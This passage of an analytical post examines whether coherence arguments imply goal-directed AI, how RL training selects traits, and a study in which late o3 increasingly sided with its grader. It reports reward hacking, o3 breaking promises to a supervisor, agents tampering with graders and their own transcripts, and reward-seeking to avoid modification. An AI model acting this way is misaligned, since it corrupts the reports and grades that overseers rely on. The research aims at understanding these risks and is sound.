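Another commenter replied that the case for worrying about AI needs two premises. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, an assumption that needs a reason behind it. The second is that an extremely competent agent to which outcomes matter will behave dangerously, for instance by seeking power. In the commenter's reading, Shah was saying only that the first premise can't be left out. The commenter agreed that training is a good reason to accept that premise, and that developers already train models in a way that supports it, but coherence alone doesn't provide this reason. The commenter expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but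 thinks the lack of a proof gives people trying to make AI safe an important opportunity.

The discussion then turned to Shah's title, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. One reader said the title was false and had misled many people, although the post itself made a valid point. A defender answered that the usual arguments start with an agent that skillfully satisfies its own preferences, whatever they are, and that nothing about goals follows from that. If doing better is measured only by future outcomes, goal-directedness does follow, but the argument is then partly circular.

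The critic objected that "coherence arguments" covers a broad family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument about training. The reply was that Yudkowsky had combined two claims. The first is a prediction that developers will keep training models on long tasks, which selects for agents good at steering toward outcomes. The second is that such agents will behave like utility maximizers, and people normally call only this second claim a coherence argument.

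The defender has the better case, because Shah was writing about what the theorems entail. But the title could easily mislead someone who reads only that, since Shah never denied that training might produce goal-directed systems. The division into two claims matters more than the title, because experiments can test the first claim.

The commenter who had asked for the missing premise also gave an example of how it can fail. In a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market, the students don't care how much play money they end up with and only want prices to show their favorite funny numbers, so easy profits remain available all day. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the coherent traders in control of prices. That is true if enough students are trying to make money and going broke removes a trader from the market. Whether training works the same way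 depends on what it rewards.

### Which habits does training remove?

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches this question with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. The simplest version covers a case in which each round of training multiplies the probability of every response in proportion to its reward. If a trait is either present or absent in each response, then

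change in the trait's frequency = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with the trait tend to earn more than the others.

Suppose an agent takes a pointless detour in 20% of its attempts. Attempts with a detour get an average reward of 0.4 and direct ones get 0.6, so the overall average is 0.56. The covariance between taking a detour and reward is 0.2 · 0.8 · (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.032. One round of training therefore reduces the frequency of detours by 0.032 / 0.56, or about 0.057, from 20% to 14.3%. After many rounds, hardly any detours will remain, as Yudkowsky predicts.

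But if detours don't affect the score, the covariance is zero and this kind of training leaves them at 20%. For example, the delivery robot's lamp flashes use up charge, but a grader that counts only delivered parcels won't penalize them unless the battery runs out on the way.

A trait can even spread without contributing to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking* describes an experiment that trained a small artificial policy with a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. The actions also had a second trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no available action showed the trait, training couldn't change it. By the same reasoning, training has no direct effect on a preference that never shows up in the agent's behavior during training.

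Training can also produce circular behavior. OpenAI describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. The agent earned rewards on every lap, even though the boat got no closer to the finish. So Yudkowsky's claim holds for circles that lower the reward, and whether a circle does so depends on how the designers calculate the reward.

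### Strategies that work everywhere

An arbitrary habit that does well in one environment may be useless in another. This gives an advantage to strategies that do well in many environments, such as finding out what the grader rewards.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common in training. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare at first and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough.

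A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that training lasts 100 rounds, and that each round in which a strategy is useful multiplies its weight by 1.1. Thinking about the grader is useful in every round, but it starts out with a thousandth of the weight of each specialized habit. With two kinds of task, each habit is useful in 50 rounds:

| Kinds of task | Growth of grader strategy | Growth of each specialized habit | Final weight of grader strategy relative to one habit |
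|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,781 | 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,781 | 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 | 5.3 |

For the same total amount of training, the grader strategy becomes more common than each of the habits when there are ten kinds of task, but stays rarer when there are two.

This supports part of what Yudkowsky says, because varied training does work against preferences tied to particular situations. But the winning strategy in the example is aimed at the grade, and wanting high grades isn't the same as wanting the results the grader was supposed to measure.

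### Models that side with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in OpenAI models. It is hard to see in ordinary behavior, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. So the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents.

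The documents for one copy describe a grader that favors a certain behavior, and users or company leaders who oppose it. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If R is how often the model shows the behavior, the measure is

R(grader in favor, other party opposed) − R(grader opposed, other party in favor)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's wishes over the other party's. The researchers needed two parties because models inferred one party's wishes from another's. For example, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a particular coding style, it inferred that the leadership must want that style too. The two-party version worked better, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please.

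Højmark and colleagues then tested early and late versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the work:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
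|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

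This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what late o3 did. It also counts against the model simply wanting to complete tasks, since it kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. OpenAI's review of the July incident is consistent with this. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, elaborate forms of cheating became more common and training reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the agents' later behavior.

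Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect, however. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a single attempt made during a course, so it can't overturn the o3 results. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

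Their method also has the familiar limitation that it works only if the model's own concept of a grader matches the one in the documents. They think it does, because a capable model has good reason to distinguish its user, its developer and whatever scores its work. That is more plausible than assuming a model distinguishes the garage from the mail room just because an observer does. Still, the researchers chose the parties, and if a model tracked something else, their measurements might not show it clearly.

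### What kind of outcome is a grade?

A grade doesn't correspond exactly to a world state or a history, the two usual choices of outcome. Suppose a grader reads the whole transcript, its record of the history, and returns a pass or a fail. Two runs that leave the world in the same state can get different grades because one broke a rule along the way, and runs that leave it in different states can both pass. A utility function over these grades is a utility function over histories that treats all passing histories as equally good.

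The grade is also a number that someone or something records, and the record is part of the state of the world. An agent might want a recorded pass, or it might want its history to deserve a pass. The difference doesn't matter in an honest run with a reliable grader, but only an agent that wants the recorded pass gains by changing the record, and it may gain a great deal. The July agents looked for ways to trick or tamper with the grader, and at least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. A recorded pass therefore seems to describe their goal better than a history that deserved to pass.

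It may not have been their final goal, either. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if beliefs about the grader guide its behavior, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The two kinds of model would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect them. If a model cared only about grades and nobody was grading, any behavior would maximize its utility. A model that valued approval only as a means could then pursue whatever it had wanted approval for.

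The designers of a training process can also reward the history directly, with the kind of history-dependent reward that Bowling and colleagues studied. Training might therefore make the agent prefer histories in which it never leaves its test environment, even when leaving would produce a better result. Yudkowsky's argument is about environments that grade later outcomes, so it gives no reason to expect training to remove a preference that the grader rewards.

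OpenAI has been moving in this direction since the incident by expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. They could also change the conclusion about an off switch. Counting final states or observation histories favored staying on, but if a grader gives its highest marks to runs in which the agent stops when it should, an agent that wants high marks has a reason to stop.

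The weakness of such a grader is that it has to rely on a record of what happened. The July agents wanted to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed that a grader would read them to check how they had found their answers.
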